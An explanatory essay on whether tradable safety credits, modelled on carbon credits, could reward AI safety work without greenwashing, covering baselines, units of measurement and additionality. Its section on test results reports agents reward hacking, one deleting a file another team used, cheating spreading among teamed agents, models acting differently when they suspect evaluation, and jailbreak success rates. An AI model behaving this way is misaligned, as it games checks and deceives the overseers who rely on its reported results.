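# Tradable safety credits for AI companies: could they reward real safety work without becoming greenwashing?

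## What a safety credit is and why it has been suggested

A safety credit would be a tradable certificate for a stated amount of safety work, or of risk reduction, by an artificial intelligence (AI) company. The company that did the work would earn the certificate and could sell it to another company that needs or wants one. The idea is modelled on carbon markets, where someone who keeps a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere can earn a credit and sell it to a company that goes on emitting. Safety work includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what it does in use, and protecting it from theft. No market in safety credits exists yet. The economic argument for creating one is that companies do too little of an activity when much of the benefit goes to others, and a payment can correct that.

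### Why a developer may spend too little

A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, pays the whole cost of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a research project costs $10 million, saves the company $6 million in accidents and lost customers, and is worth another $20 million to everyone else. Society would gain from the project, but the company would lose $4 million, so it doesn't do the research. If the company could sell credits for the work for $5 million, the project would go ahead. The weakness of the idea is that a buyer could spend that $5 million on research the company would have done anyway, as it would if the research were worth $11 million to the company.

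Much of the benefit of safety work would go to others, partly because a company can lose no more than it owns. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, compares the possible damage from AI with Hurricane Katrina, which cost an estimated $125 billion, and with the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. No AI company could pay for a catastrophe as large as the pandemic. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The victims bear any loss beyond the point of bankruptcy, so the company has no financial reason to prevent that additional loss.

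Competitors also benefit from a developer's safety work, because once it publishes a good method for detecting dangerous behaviour in a model, they can copy it for free. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, calls this the appropriability problem, but also gives an example of a company that benefited from sharing its safety work. In 1959, when the car industry believed that safety did not sell, Volvo let its competitors use the three-point seat belt and built a lasting reputation on it. However, Volvo's customers could see a seat belt and understand what it did, which is much harder with a method for training or monitoring an AI model.

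Safety testing also takes time. If one developer holds back a model for two more months of testing, a rival may reach the market first. Researchers call the extra cost of deploying a safe system, compared with an equally capable unsafe one, the "safety tax". According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), developers who do not bear the full risk of a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) may cut safety spending to improve their chance of being first. Each developer might prefer that everyone slowed down, but none wants to slow down alone.

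*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model to show why an AI provider may underinvest in safety even in ordinary business. In the model, several competing firms build products on one provider's system. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training before it bargains with each firm over the fee. Because the bargain splits the gains, the provider recovers only part of what the extra safety is worth to its customers, so it may spend less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. Competition generally has the opposite effect on the firms, pushing them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model covers everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophic risks, so the result provides little evidence about the dangers that worry Friedman.

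The theoretical case that AI companies underspend on safety is stronger than the direct evidence. Arbel's best example is OpenAI, which publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but later gave the team only 1% to 2%. One team at one company can't show what the whole industry does. But OpenAI was not short of money, so if its case is typical, a credit would have to change how a rich company divides its staff and chips.

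Developers already spend some money on safety. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes companies as funding safety up to the point where another dollar spent on it brings as much commercial benefit as another dollar spent on making models more capable. Outside money may therefore achieve little if it funds work close to what companies already have reason to do. A useful credit would have to pay for safety work that companies would not fund on their own.

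### Permits, credits and offsets

Carbon markets use two systems, and a safety market would have to choose between them. In cap-and-trade, a regulator fixes the total amount of an activity, divides that total into permits, and makes each company hand in one permit for every unit it uses. *The Carbon Market Challenge* (Betz, Michaelowa et al., 2022) calls these permits allowances; in a carbon market, each one covers one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. The regulator gives the permits away or auctions them. A company that can cut its emissions cheaply can then sell its spare permits to one that cannot, without changing the total.

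Baseline-and-credit starts from an estimate instead of a total. A regulator or a private standards body estimates what emissions would have been without a certain project. That estimate is the baseline. The definition in the Australian Climate Change Authority's *Key characteristics of baseline and credit schemes* makes the number of credits a simple subtraction:

credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions

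Suppose a factory with a baseline of 50 tonnes emits 40 and earns 10 credits. A second factory, which has promised to stay at 50 tonnes, buys the credits and emits 60. If the baseline was right, the two factories together emit 100 tonnes, the same as without the trade, so even a perfect credit doesn't lower total emissions when its buyer uses it this way. But if the first factory would have emitted 43 tonnes anyway, its real cut was only 3 tonnes. The buyer still emits an extra 10, so the trade raises total emissions by 7 tonnes.

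A cap would limit the damage from such errors, because a company cannot create permits by persuading someone to accept a generous estimate. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) point out in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that a credit scheme on its own could in theory issue unlimited credits, since every new company that comes in below the baseline earns some. In a growing industry, total emissions can rise while the scheme keeps rewarding reductions. This problem is fairly relevant to AI, where new developers and models keep arriving.

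A credit becomes an "offset" when its buyer counts it against harm or risk that the buyer continues to cause. A foundation that bought a carbon credit only to cancel it would not be offsetting anything. Offsets had an early role in American air-pollution law. Amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1977 let companies build new plants in areas with dirty air if they paid for emissions cuts at existing plants nearby (Aldy and Halem, 2022, *The Evolving Role of Greenhouse Gas Emission Offsets in Combating Climate Change*). Some areas required cuts larger than the new plant's expected emissions, so each deal could make the air cleaner.

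The two systems can also be combined. California, for example, lets companies under its cap hand in offset credits in place of permits, ton for ton. Because the credits come from outside the cap, each one lets the capped companies emit one more ton. That extra ton is canceled out only if a ton was really saved elsewhere.

Trading credits is attractive because it lets a buyer pay someone else who can do the work more cheaply. A developer with an experienced safety team might find flaws in AI systems for a fraction of what a newcomer would spend, so the newcomer could buy credits from that developer. A certificate for such work would belong to the baseline-and-credit family, because nobody can yet measure the total risk from AI, let alone cap it.

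### The life of one credit

Alder, an imaginary developer, wants to build a monitor, a program that watches AI agents as they work inside a company's computer systems and raises an alarm when one tries to hide what it is doing. Alder plans to publish the monitor so that other companies can use it. Alder applies to a registry, the body that sets the crediting rules, issues credits and records who owns them. Under this registry's rules, one credit stands for 1,000 hours of qualified safety research. Hours are a crude unit, but they keep the arithmetic easy.

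Alder expects the project to take 30,000 hours. It had budgeted for 10,000 hours of monitoring work before it heard about credits, so the registry sets the baseline at 10,000. When the work ends, an outside verifier checks the staff records and tests the monitor. The verifier accepts 28,000 hours and rejects 2,000 that went into speeding up a commercial product. The registry subtracts the baseline and issues 18 credits, each with its own serial number.

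Birch, a rival developer, buys ten of them for $150,000 each, leaving Alder with eight to sell. The registry moves the ten serial numbers to Birch's account. Birch could hold or resell the credits, but it decides to use them, perhaps to meet a legal requirement or to back up a statement in its annual report. The registry then retires the credits by marking their serial numbers as spent, so nobody can sell or use them again.

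Carbon markets already follow much the same sequence. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set up the Clean Development Mechanism to credit projects in developing countries, and the mechanism's board has rules for registering projects, estimating reductions, approving independent auditors and issuing credits. Betz and colleagues stress that credits are issued only after a verifier has confirmed the result, whereas a regulator hands out permits in advance. Alder would therefore have to pay its researchers long before Birch pays Alder, which suits a rich developer better than a small safety laboratory. The serial numbers and the retirement step guard against double counting; *Cap and Trade Basics*, a guide from the American climate policy organisation C2ES, requires that only one party take credit for any offset.

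The verifier can check hours and read code, but it can't check the baseline in the same way, because the baseline is what Alder would have done without the credits. If Alder would have put 20,000 hours into monitoring anyway because its customers were asking for it, then the credits brought about 8,000 hours of new work. Ten of the 18 certificates would represent no additional work, and no one could tell which ten from the serial numbers.

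### The nearest proposals

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a complete design for a safety credit that AI companies could trade, with a named unit, baseline and verifier. Several proposals come close in different ways.

Two of them are based on cap-and-trade. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, would cap the computing power used in high-stakes training runs and require fewer permits from developers whose safeguards do well in independent evaluations. Bornstein and Bedi would give AI companies tradable allowances for the electricity they use to run their models, to reward efficiency. Both schemes have companies trade a quantity that can be metered. Safety work only reduces the number of permits a developer needs in Christoph's scheme, and it isn't part of the formula for Bornstein and Bedi's allowances.

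Risk tokens would make users pay more for dangerous requests. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Under this proposal, a question about how proteins fold would cost the usual rate, while repeated questions about making a toxin would cost exponentially more with each attempt. The proposal rests on the observation that successfully talking a model out of its safeguards often takes between 50 and 500 tries, which now cost a few dollars in total and would then cost hundreds or thousands. A simple version would classify questions and answers by how dangerous they are. A more ambitious one would estimate the danger from the model's internal activity, which researchers can so far do only slowly and for short texts. The tokens would not be traded. The company that runs the model would collect the surcharge, so it would earn more from dangerous questions,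 and the scheme would not directly reward safety research.

Impact markets are the closest in form to safety credits. In an impact market, someone who does a piece of work, such as AI safety research, issues a certificate for it, and donors buy the certificate once the work has proved useful. Investors can fund the work early and share in the proceeds when the certificate is sold. One AI safety platform planned to trade standard "impact credits", openly modelled on carbon credits, which evaluators would award and governments or foundations would buy. In practice, impact markets have developed more slowly. *What happened to impact markets?* describes how Manifund, a charitable funding platform that began with impact markets, turned to regranting, in which chosen individuals give away a budget on a donor's behalf. Manifund's staff still consider impact markets the best system they know for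 coordinating charity on a large scale.

One objection to impact markets also applies to safety credits. As *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* explains, a certificate holder profits if a project does good but pays nothing if it does harm, so risky projects look better than they are. Some safety research also helps companies build more powerful models. A developer could sell credits for the safety benefits of such work while others bear the risks from those models. Impact markets at least don't give buyers permission to cause harm in return for their money, because the buyers are donors.

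The broadest proposal involves no certificate at all. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, want insurers, auditors, large customers and investors to put pressure on AI companies, with standard disclosures to tell them which companies are risky. They describe the value of an AI investment with a formula:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

E(X) is the average return the investor expects, σ(X) measures how widely the return might vary, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes that uncertainty. A company that makes its systems more predictable lowers σ(X) and becomes worth more. Tomei and colleagues illustrate this kind of pressure with commercial property owners who installed new roofs after insurers raised premiums in disaster-prone places. Those roofs protected the owners' own buildings, and E(X) similarly includes only the investor's own returns unless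 someone deliberately adds the harm to others. A safety credit would have to add that harm. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect the public.

### Who would buy, and when a purchase is greenwashing

The strongest reason for Birch to spend its $1.5 million would be a legal duty. A government might require every frontier developer to carry out a certain amount of safety research and accept credits for part of it, much as some governments accept carbon credits from companies under a cap. The largest demand for Clean Development Mechanism credits came from European companies that could use them in place of permits. In 2012 projects generated credits for 350 million tonnes. The European Union then restricted which credits counted because it doubted their quality, and by 2020 the yearly number had fallen by more than 80%. But according to Offset Guide's *Understanding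 Carbon Credits*, credits in a compliance programme tend to sell at similar prices whatever project they came from. A buyer who only has to satisfy the rules has no reason to pay more for better work, so the quality of the work depends on what the rules require.

Birch might instead want to make a voluntary claim. Universities and companies buy carbon credits to show progress towards climate goals they set themselves, and an AI company could buy safety credits to impress customers, staff or regulators. Such a buyer wants credits that look good, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the research behind them is any good.

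A third possibility is that governments reward companies for holding credits. Arbel proposes that companies with a strong safety record should get priority in government purchasing and faster security clearances. If a government counted credits as part of that record, they would be worth money to any company bidding for a contract. But Arbel's proposal is meant to reward a company's own safety work. If credits were tradable, a company that neglected its own safety could win a contract by buying credits from a competitor.

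A credit is greenwashing when it lets a buyer claim or do more than the real risk reduction behind it justifies, whatever the buyer's reason for buying it. Greenwashing usually means claiming more environmental benefit than a company has delivered. *Beware safety washing* applies the idea to AI, where safetywashing means presenting work as a safety gain when it reduces risk little or not at all. The definition here covers actions as well as claims because a credit can do harm even if the buyer never advertises it. For example, Aldy and Halem describe "paper tons", which are emissions reductions that were sold but never happened. A company that holds them may emit more without making any public claim.

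Whether Birch passes the test with its ten credits depends on what it claims about them and what they allow it to skip. Birch can fairly say "We paid for 10,000 hours of research on monitoring AI agents" if the hours were real and Alder would not have worked them otherwise. Saying "We have offset the risk of our new model" is greenwashing unless someone can show that Alder's monitor removes as much risk as the model adds. If the credits allow Birch to skip 10,000 hours of testing on that model, Birch fails if that testing would have prevented more harm than the monitor does, even if it never mentions the credits to anyone.

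## What one credit would count: effort, test results or reduced risk

Alder's registry counted hours, but it had other options. Suppose Alder's monitor catches 80% of the hidden sabotage in a standard test, compared with 60% for older monitors, and also makes a disaster caused by AI agents slightly less likely. The registry could issue credits for the 18,000 extra hours, the 20-point gain on the test, or the lower chance of a disaster. Society cares about preventing the disaster, but the units closest to that goal are also the hardest to measure.

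### Effort

Effort means money, staff time or computing power spent on safety. Companies keep payroll records, and data centres log which jobs ran on which chips, so a verifier with access to these records might measure effort to within a few percent. Money is the weakest measure, because a company doesn't double its safety work by doubling its researchers' pay. Chip-hours avoid that problem, though a registry would have to adjust them as chips get faster.

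A verifier who can't see a company's records has very little to go on. In 2023, OpenAI promised computing power to its "superalignment" safety team. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), recounts that the company disbanded the team less than a year later and that both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Until then, people outside OpenAI had no way to check whether it was keeping its promise.

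Accounts differ even on the size of the promise. ARI describes it as 20% of OpenAI's compute budget, while Arbel describes it as 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. If a company had 100,000 chips when it made such a promise and 500,000 two years later, the promise would then cover 100,000 chips under ARI's description but only 20,000 under Arbel's. A registry would have to settle the wording before anyone started counting.

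It would also need access to confidential information. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information, which rarely has enough detail to support a firm conclusion. The paper argues that auditors should see confidential information, including how a company allocates its compute. An auditor with that access could have found out fairly quickly whether OpenAI's team was getting 20% or 2%.

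Even with access, someone must still decide which chip-hours count as safety work. ARI's proposal lists eight kinds of qualifying research, including data privacy, transparency, and how people and AI systems work together. A company that sells a chatbot would do some of this anyway to improve its product, so it could relabel existing research as safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes a related habit, "safety by association", in which people tend to treat a paper as safety research because a safety team wrote it, even when another team could have published much the same work as ordinary capability research.

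Much of the work also has both effects. Training a model to follow its user's intentions makes it less likely to do harm by mistake and easier to sell. Alder's verifier rejected the hours spent on a commercial product, but a good monitor also helps sell AI agents, since customers will trust them with more work if something is watching them. The verifier could therefore have defended a much lower figure than 28,000. So effort can be measured precisely only after someone has made a fairly arbitrary decision about which work counts.

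Suppose the registry draws a sensible line and counts perfectly. More effort still need not mean less risk, because the same company may be making its models more powerful at the same time. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* captures this with two equations:

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

X_p is the compute a developer uses for performance, and p is the resulting performance. X_s is the compute it uses for safety, and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. A and B are constants, while α and β describe how quickly extra compute produces gains. θ, the important term, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

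Suppose a developer has 99 to 1 odds of avoiding disaster, a 1% chance of disaster, and doubles its spending on both safety and performance. Suppose also that α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 2, the odds fall to 70 to 1 and the chance of disaster rises to 1.4%. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to about 118 to 1 and the chance of disaster falls to 0.8%. A registry that counted chip-hours would issue the same number of credits in both cases. The paper leaves θ open, and its value for today's models is unknown.

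### Test results

A registry could instead count scores on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score measures the model rather than the company's spending, but it can improve for reasons unrelated to safety work.

Ren and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which cover areas such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. To combine the 12 results, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. That single number captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, with scores arranged so that higher always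 meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This is 100% when the rankings are identical, about zero when they are unrelated, and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. Some of their results were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
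| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes common in the United States | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
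| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are capability tests labelled as safety tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability.

If a registry awarded credits for higher TruthfulQA scores, a developer could earn them by training a larger model. The improvement would be real in one sense, since a model that avoids common misconceptions misleads fewer people. But the developer was going to train the larger model anyway, so the buyer's money would not have caused the improvement.

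When the correlation is strongly negative, as with biosecurity, the weakest models get the best safety scores because they know too little to help anyone build a weapon. A registry that compared companies would therefore give the most credits to the company with the weakest model. It would do better to compare the same model before and after safety training, so that developers earned credits for removing dangerous knowledge. Ren and colleagues consider these benchmarks hard to abuse because ordinary progress worsens the score, so an improvement probably took deliberate work.

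Small choices in the scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. For example, there are two common measures of calibration, which is whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The Brier score averages the squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. Across language models, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because a model that is nearly always right and highly confident scores well almost automatically. A registry that used the Brier score would therefore mostly reward accuracy. Root mean squared calibration error compares stated confidence only with how often the model is right at that level of confidence, and its correlation with accuracy was 20.1%.

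These figures come from models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, so a registry couldn't rely on them today. Ren and colleagues suspected that some older robustness tests had once measured something distinct from capability but had since come to measure capability. A crediting rule would have to require the same check for each new generation of models.

Newer tests measure what AI agents do when they have a job to finish. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the check on a task without doing the task properly. Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios, records the share of runs in which the agent cheated, and averages the results. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage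 deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The results for 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A gap that large is unlikely to be noise, but smaller differences are less certain. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The earlier Claude Opus 5 had scored 14.1%. If one credit stood for one percentage point, Anthropic would earn ten credits for the improvement. Even if the older score were exact, the right number could be from about 6 to 13. An error of that size is tolerable, and quality measurements for most goods traded by quality are probably less accurate.

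The registry's choice of test matters more. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates, but Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on a different Gray Swan benchmark, which tests whether hidden instructions in a web page or document can hijack an agent. Google would do well if credits rewarded resistance to hijacking, but badly if they rewarded not cheating. A registry could combine the benchmarks into one number, but it would have to decide how many hijackings are as bad as one instance of cheating.

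Scores also don't rise and fall in proportion to danger. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical weapons misuse, single attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon, a fourfold difference. But a determined attacker would try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 51% against GPT-6.2 Astra and about 95% against Gemini 4 Neon, less than a twofold difference. After 200 attempts, both figures would be above 90%. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and a company can ban a user who keeps trying. Still, a registry that paid for each percentage point would pay the same for improvements of very different value.

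A model can appear to have solved a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, according to its report *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Cheating is hard to detect because testers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot it, and both can be unreliable, as Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. Efroni builds opportunities for cheating into the tasks, so that a program can tell automatically when an agent takes one. This makes the count of cheating much more reliable, but it covers the loopholes that testers planted and can miss others they didn't think of.

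An agent's behaviour also depends on the agents it works with. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so when the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A registry that tested agents one at a time could therefore issue full credits for a model that cheats once a customer runs it in a team.

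Models may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This matters only if the suspicion changes what the model does, and Anthropic's own audit found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company said little about how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. A verifier would need that information to correct the score.

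Test results are still a more informative unit than effort. A private test, whose questions developers can't train on, can separate very careful models from very careless ones, and repeated runs can show how precise the score is. But a score measures one kind of behaviour under one set of conditions, and nobody has a formula for converting a drop in cheating from 8% to 1% into a change in the chance of a catastrophe.

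### Reduced risk

The third unit would count the change in risk directly. If p₀ is the yearly probability of a certain harm before a safety measure, p₁ the probability afterwards, and L the loss if the harm happens, then

reduction in expected loss = (p₀ − p₁) × L

A credit for reduced risk would be the nearest equivalent to the tonne of carbon dioxide in carbon markets. Buyers could compare a monitoring system to a stronger data-centre lock, because both would be valued by the reduction in expected loss, in dollars. The credit would not depend on how much a company spent or which test it passed.

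Researchers have begun to estimate such numbers for AI. One of the most detailed attempts is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, who modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each, they estimated the yearly damage from four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

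In an example with invented numbers, 100 criminal gangs each make 50 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success, for a total of $100 million a year. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the success rate to 3%, the damage would rise to $300 million a year. A safeguard that prevented half of that increase would be worth $100 million a year.

To estimate what AI does to each factor, Murray and colleagues linked the factors to two cybersecurity benchmarks. They asked experts, in effect, how much more often an attack would succeed if criminals had an AI model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one of the nine models, discussed their disagreements, and answered again. The team also had AI models play the part of experts, which made it possible to cover all nine. Finally, it drew thousands of random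 values from the ranges the experts had given, to see how uncertain the total was. (This is called Monte Carlo simulation.)

The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they do, than about probabilities, which must fall between zero and one. Their estimates varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the numbers were least reliable for the more capable AI systems that worry people most. The simulated experts gave lower estimates of total risk than the human experts and were more confident. A registry could therefore change the number of credits it issued just by replacing its human panel with an AI one. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

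Uncertainty adds up quickly in a calculation like this. Suppose the experts know each of the four factors only to within half or double its best estimate. If the errors are independent, the total could range from about a quarter of the best estimate to four times it, so the estimated $100 million a year in harm from the criminal gangs could be anywhere from $25 million to $400 million. If the experts are all too optimistic or all too pessimistic, the range is wider still.

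The estimates can also go out of date within months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of the tasks on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks. By the time Murray and colleagues published their work that December, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 60%. A credit based on the February figure would have been out of date by then.

Cybercrime estimates are unusually easy to check because cybercrime happens all the time. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the yearly damage by ten and the damage hardly changes, someone can go back and find the mistake, as the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests. Nobody can check an estimate of a once-in-a-century catastrophe that way. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99% if the yearly risk is 0.1%, and still about 82% if it is 2%.

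Those two figures make a credit almost impossible to price. For example, a safety measure might cut the yearly risk of a $1 trillion AI catastrophe by a fifth. If the starting risk is 0.1%, the measure lowers it by 0.02 percentage points and is worth $0.2 billion a year. If the starting risk is 2%, the same measure lowers it by 0.4 points and is worth $4 billion a year, twenty times as much.

The example also understates the uncertainty, because it treats the other numbers as known. If the measure might cut the risk by 5% to 30%, its value runs from $50 million to $6 billion, a 120-fold range. The size of the loss is no more certain, since the two disasters that Friedman compares with AI, Hurricane Katrina and the coronavirus pandemic, differ in cost by a factor of 128.

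A registry might avoid having to estimate the starting risk by counting only the relative cut, so that Alder earned credits for "one fifth less risk". The relative cut is easier to estimate, but using it would make trades unfair. A fifth off a risk of 0.1% is worth much less than a fifth off a risk of 2%, so a buyer with a dangerous model could meet its obligations with credits from a company whose models were never very dangerous.

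The calculated reduction in risk depends on how the harm is defined. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the probability of harm can be tiny for a single conversation but high for at least one conversation during the year. If one conversation in 100 million causes a serious injury and people have a billion conversations a year, there will be about ten injuries, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. A developer that cut the rate in half would halve the number of injuries but hardly change the chance of at least one. The registry would have to specify the event and the period before it could calculate the reduction in risk.

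The same paper says that every regulator with an uncertain estimate must choose between the high end of the range, to be cautious, and the low end, to avoid unnecessary rules. For credits, the low end is the cautious choice, because a high estimate of the starting risk makes every improvement look larger. In the example above, a cautious registry would therefore issue credits for $0.2 billion. Developers would then complain, with some justification, that the registry was probably ignoring most of the value of their work.

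AI companies mostly describe catastrophic risk in words rather than numbers. In its section headings, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and unknown severe misalignment throughout the company's models as "very unlikely". METR, an outside evaluation group, broadly agreed about the level of risk but thought the evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment. It may not be possible to justify more precise estimates at present, but a registry couldn't use these descriptions to calculate how much a company had reduced risk or how many credits to issue.

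### Cookstoves and the value of a meter

Carbon credits for cleaner cooking stoves raise a similar question about what to count. A project gives poor households stoves that burn less wood or charcoal, then sells credits for the avoided emissions. It could count the stoves it hands out, which measures effort, or test a stove's efficiency in a laboratory. But the climate benefit depends on how much less fuel people burn at home, and households may keep using the old stove alongside the new one.

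Many projects estimated this from assumptions. Suppose a project gives out 1,000 stoves and claims to save 1,800 tonnes of wood a year, assuming that 90% of households use their stove and that each saves two tonnes. If only half of the households use the stove and each saves one tonne, the true saving is 500 tonnes. Each assumption is plausible, but together they inflate the claim by a factor of 3.6. The four factors in a cyber risk model multiply in the same way.

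The real figures are worse than this example. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects and estimated that only 11% of cookstove credits represented real reductions. A separate study of how cookstove projects calculate their savings, led by team member Annelise Gill-Wiehl, found the least over-crediting where projects metered households' fuel use.

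For AI, the nearest thing to a fuel meter would be a record of what models do in ordinary use. A registry could count how often agents cheat on customers' real tasks, or how often a monitor stops a real attempt at theft. This would avoid many of the problems with tests, since the agents would be doing their usual jobs in their usual teams. But it would work only for harms that are common enough to count, and would provide no evidence about a catastrophe until it was too late.

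Cheating by AI agents is also hard to detect. Meta's researchers built a benchmark called HackBench from 169 records of AI agents doing research, each containing at least one cheat. A typical record was over a million characters long and had a single cheating command among hundreds of honest ones. The best AI model tested scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. That is too inaccurate for issuing credits. Better tools could solve this problem, but the same can't be said of estimating the yearly chance of a catastrophe.

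The best unit is therefore probably a narrow test result, backed by records from real use where the harm is common enough to show up in them. The certificate should state what the tester measured, such as "cheating on these tasks fell from 14% to 4%", without converting it into lives or dollars. This would disappoint buyers who want to offset a catastrophic risk, because they could not use the credit to do so.

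Good measurement would still leave the baseline uncertain. Wind farms meter the electricity they sell, so there is little doubt about how much clean power they produce. Yet Probst and colleagues found no statistically significant emissions reductions from the wind power projects that sold credits, which suggests developers would have built most of those wind farms anyway.

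## What would have happened anyway

At one credit per percentage point, Anthropic would have earned ten credits for lowering its models' cheating rate. But it made the whole improvement when nobody was selling safety credits, so anyone who bought those ten would have paid for something that was going to happen anyway.

As in carbon markets, the number of credits is the baseline outcome minus the observed outcome, where the outcome is something bad, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide or a cheating rate. Testers can measure the observed outcome, but nobody ever observes the baseline. The registry has to estimate it, and any error goes straight into the number of credits:

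credits = (true baseline − observed outcome) + (estimated baseline − true baseline)

Only the improvement in the first bracket is additional, meaning the company would not have made it without the money from credits. The second bracket is the registry's mistake.

Suppose a registry gives every developer a baseline cheating rate of 14% and awards one credit for each percentage point below it. Cedar, an imaginary developer whose next model would have cheated 6% of the time anyway, does a little extra work and gets the rate down to 4%. It earns ten credits, but only two reflect its own work, and the other eight come from the registry setting Cedar's baseline too high. Dogwood, another imaginary developer, has a next model that would have cheated 25% of the time, and gets that down to 16%. Dogwood earns nothing for this nine-point improvement because 16% is still above the baseline.

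Cedar will obviously sign up, and Dogwood probably won't. This is adverse selection, in which the companies that need to change least join first. It does damage even if 14% is right for the average developer, because the registry's errors would cancel out only if every developer took part.

### How much of the credited work was real

Probst and colleagues have made the broadest estimate of how often carbon credits fail this test. The project types for which they could calculate a figure had received 972 million credits, each for one tonne. About 812 million of those probably represented no real reduction, which leaves about 16% that did. They calculated the real share of each project's credits as

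real share = A × I / C

C is the number of credits issued. I is the reduction in emissions, in tonnes, minus any emissions the project pushed elsewhere (leakage). A is additionality, which runs from 0 if the project would have gone ahead anyway to 1 if it depended entirely on the credits. A wind farm that would have been built without credits has an A of zero, so it scores zero even if it replaces as much coal power as its owner says.

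The results varied widely by project type. Two types destroy industrial waste gases, sulphur hexafluoride (SF6) and HFC-23, which warm the climate far more per tonne than carbon dioxide.

| Project type | Real share of credits | What the studies mainly tested |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power, China | 0% | Whether the farms needed the money |
| Improved forest management, United States | 0% | Logging and tree growth, against similar land |
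| Cookstoves | 11% | Fuel savings |
| SF6 destruction | 16% | Gas produced with and without credits |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Forest loss, against similar land |
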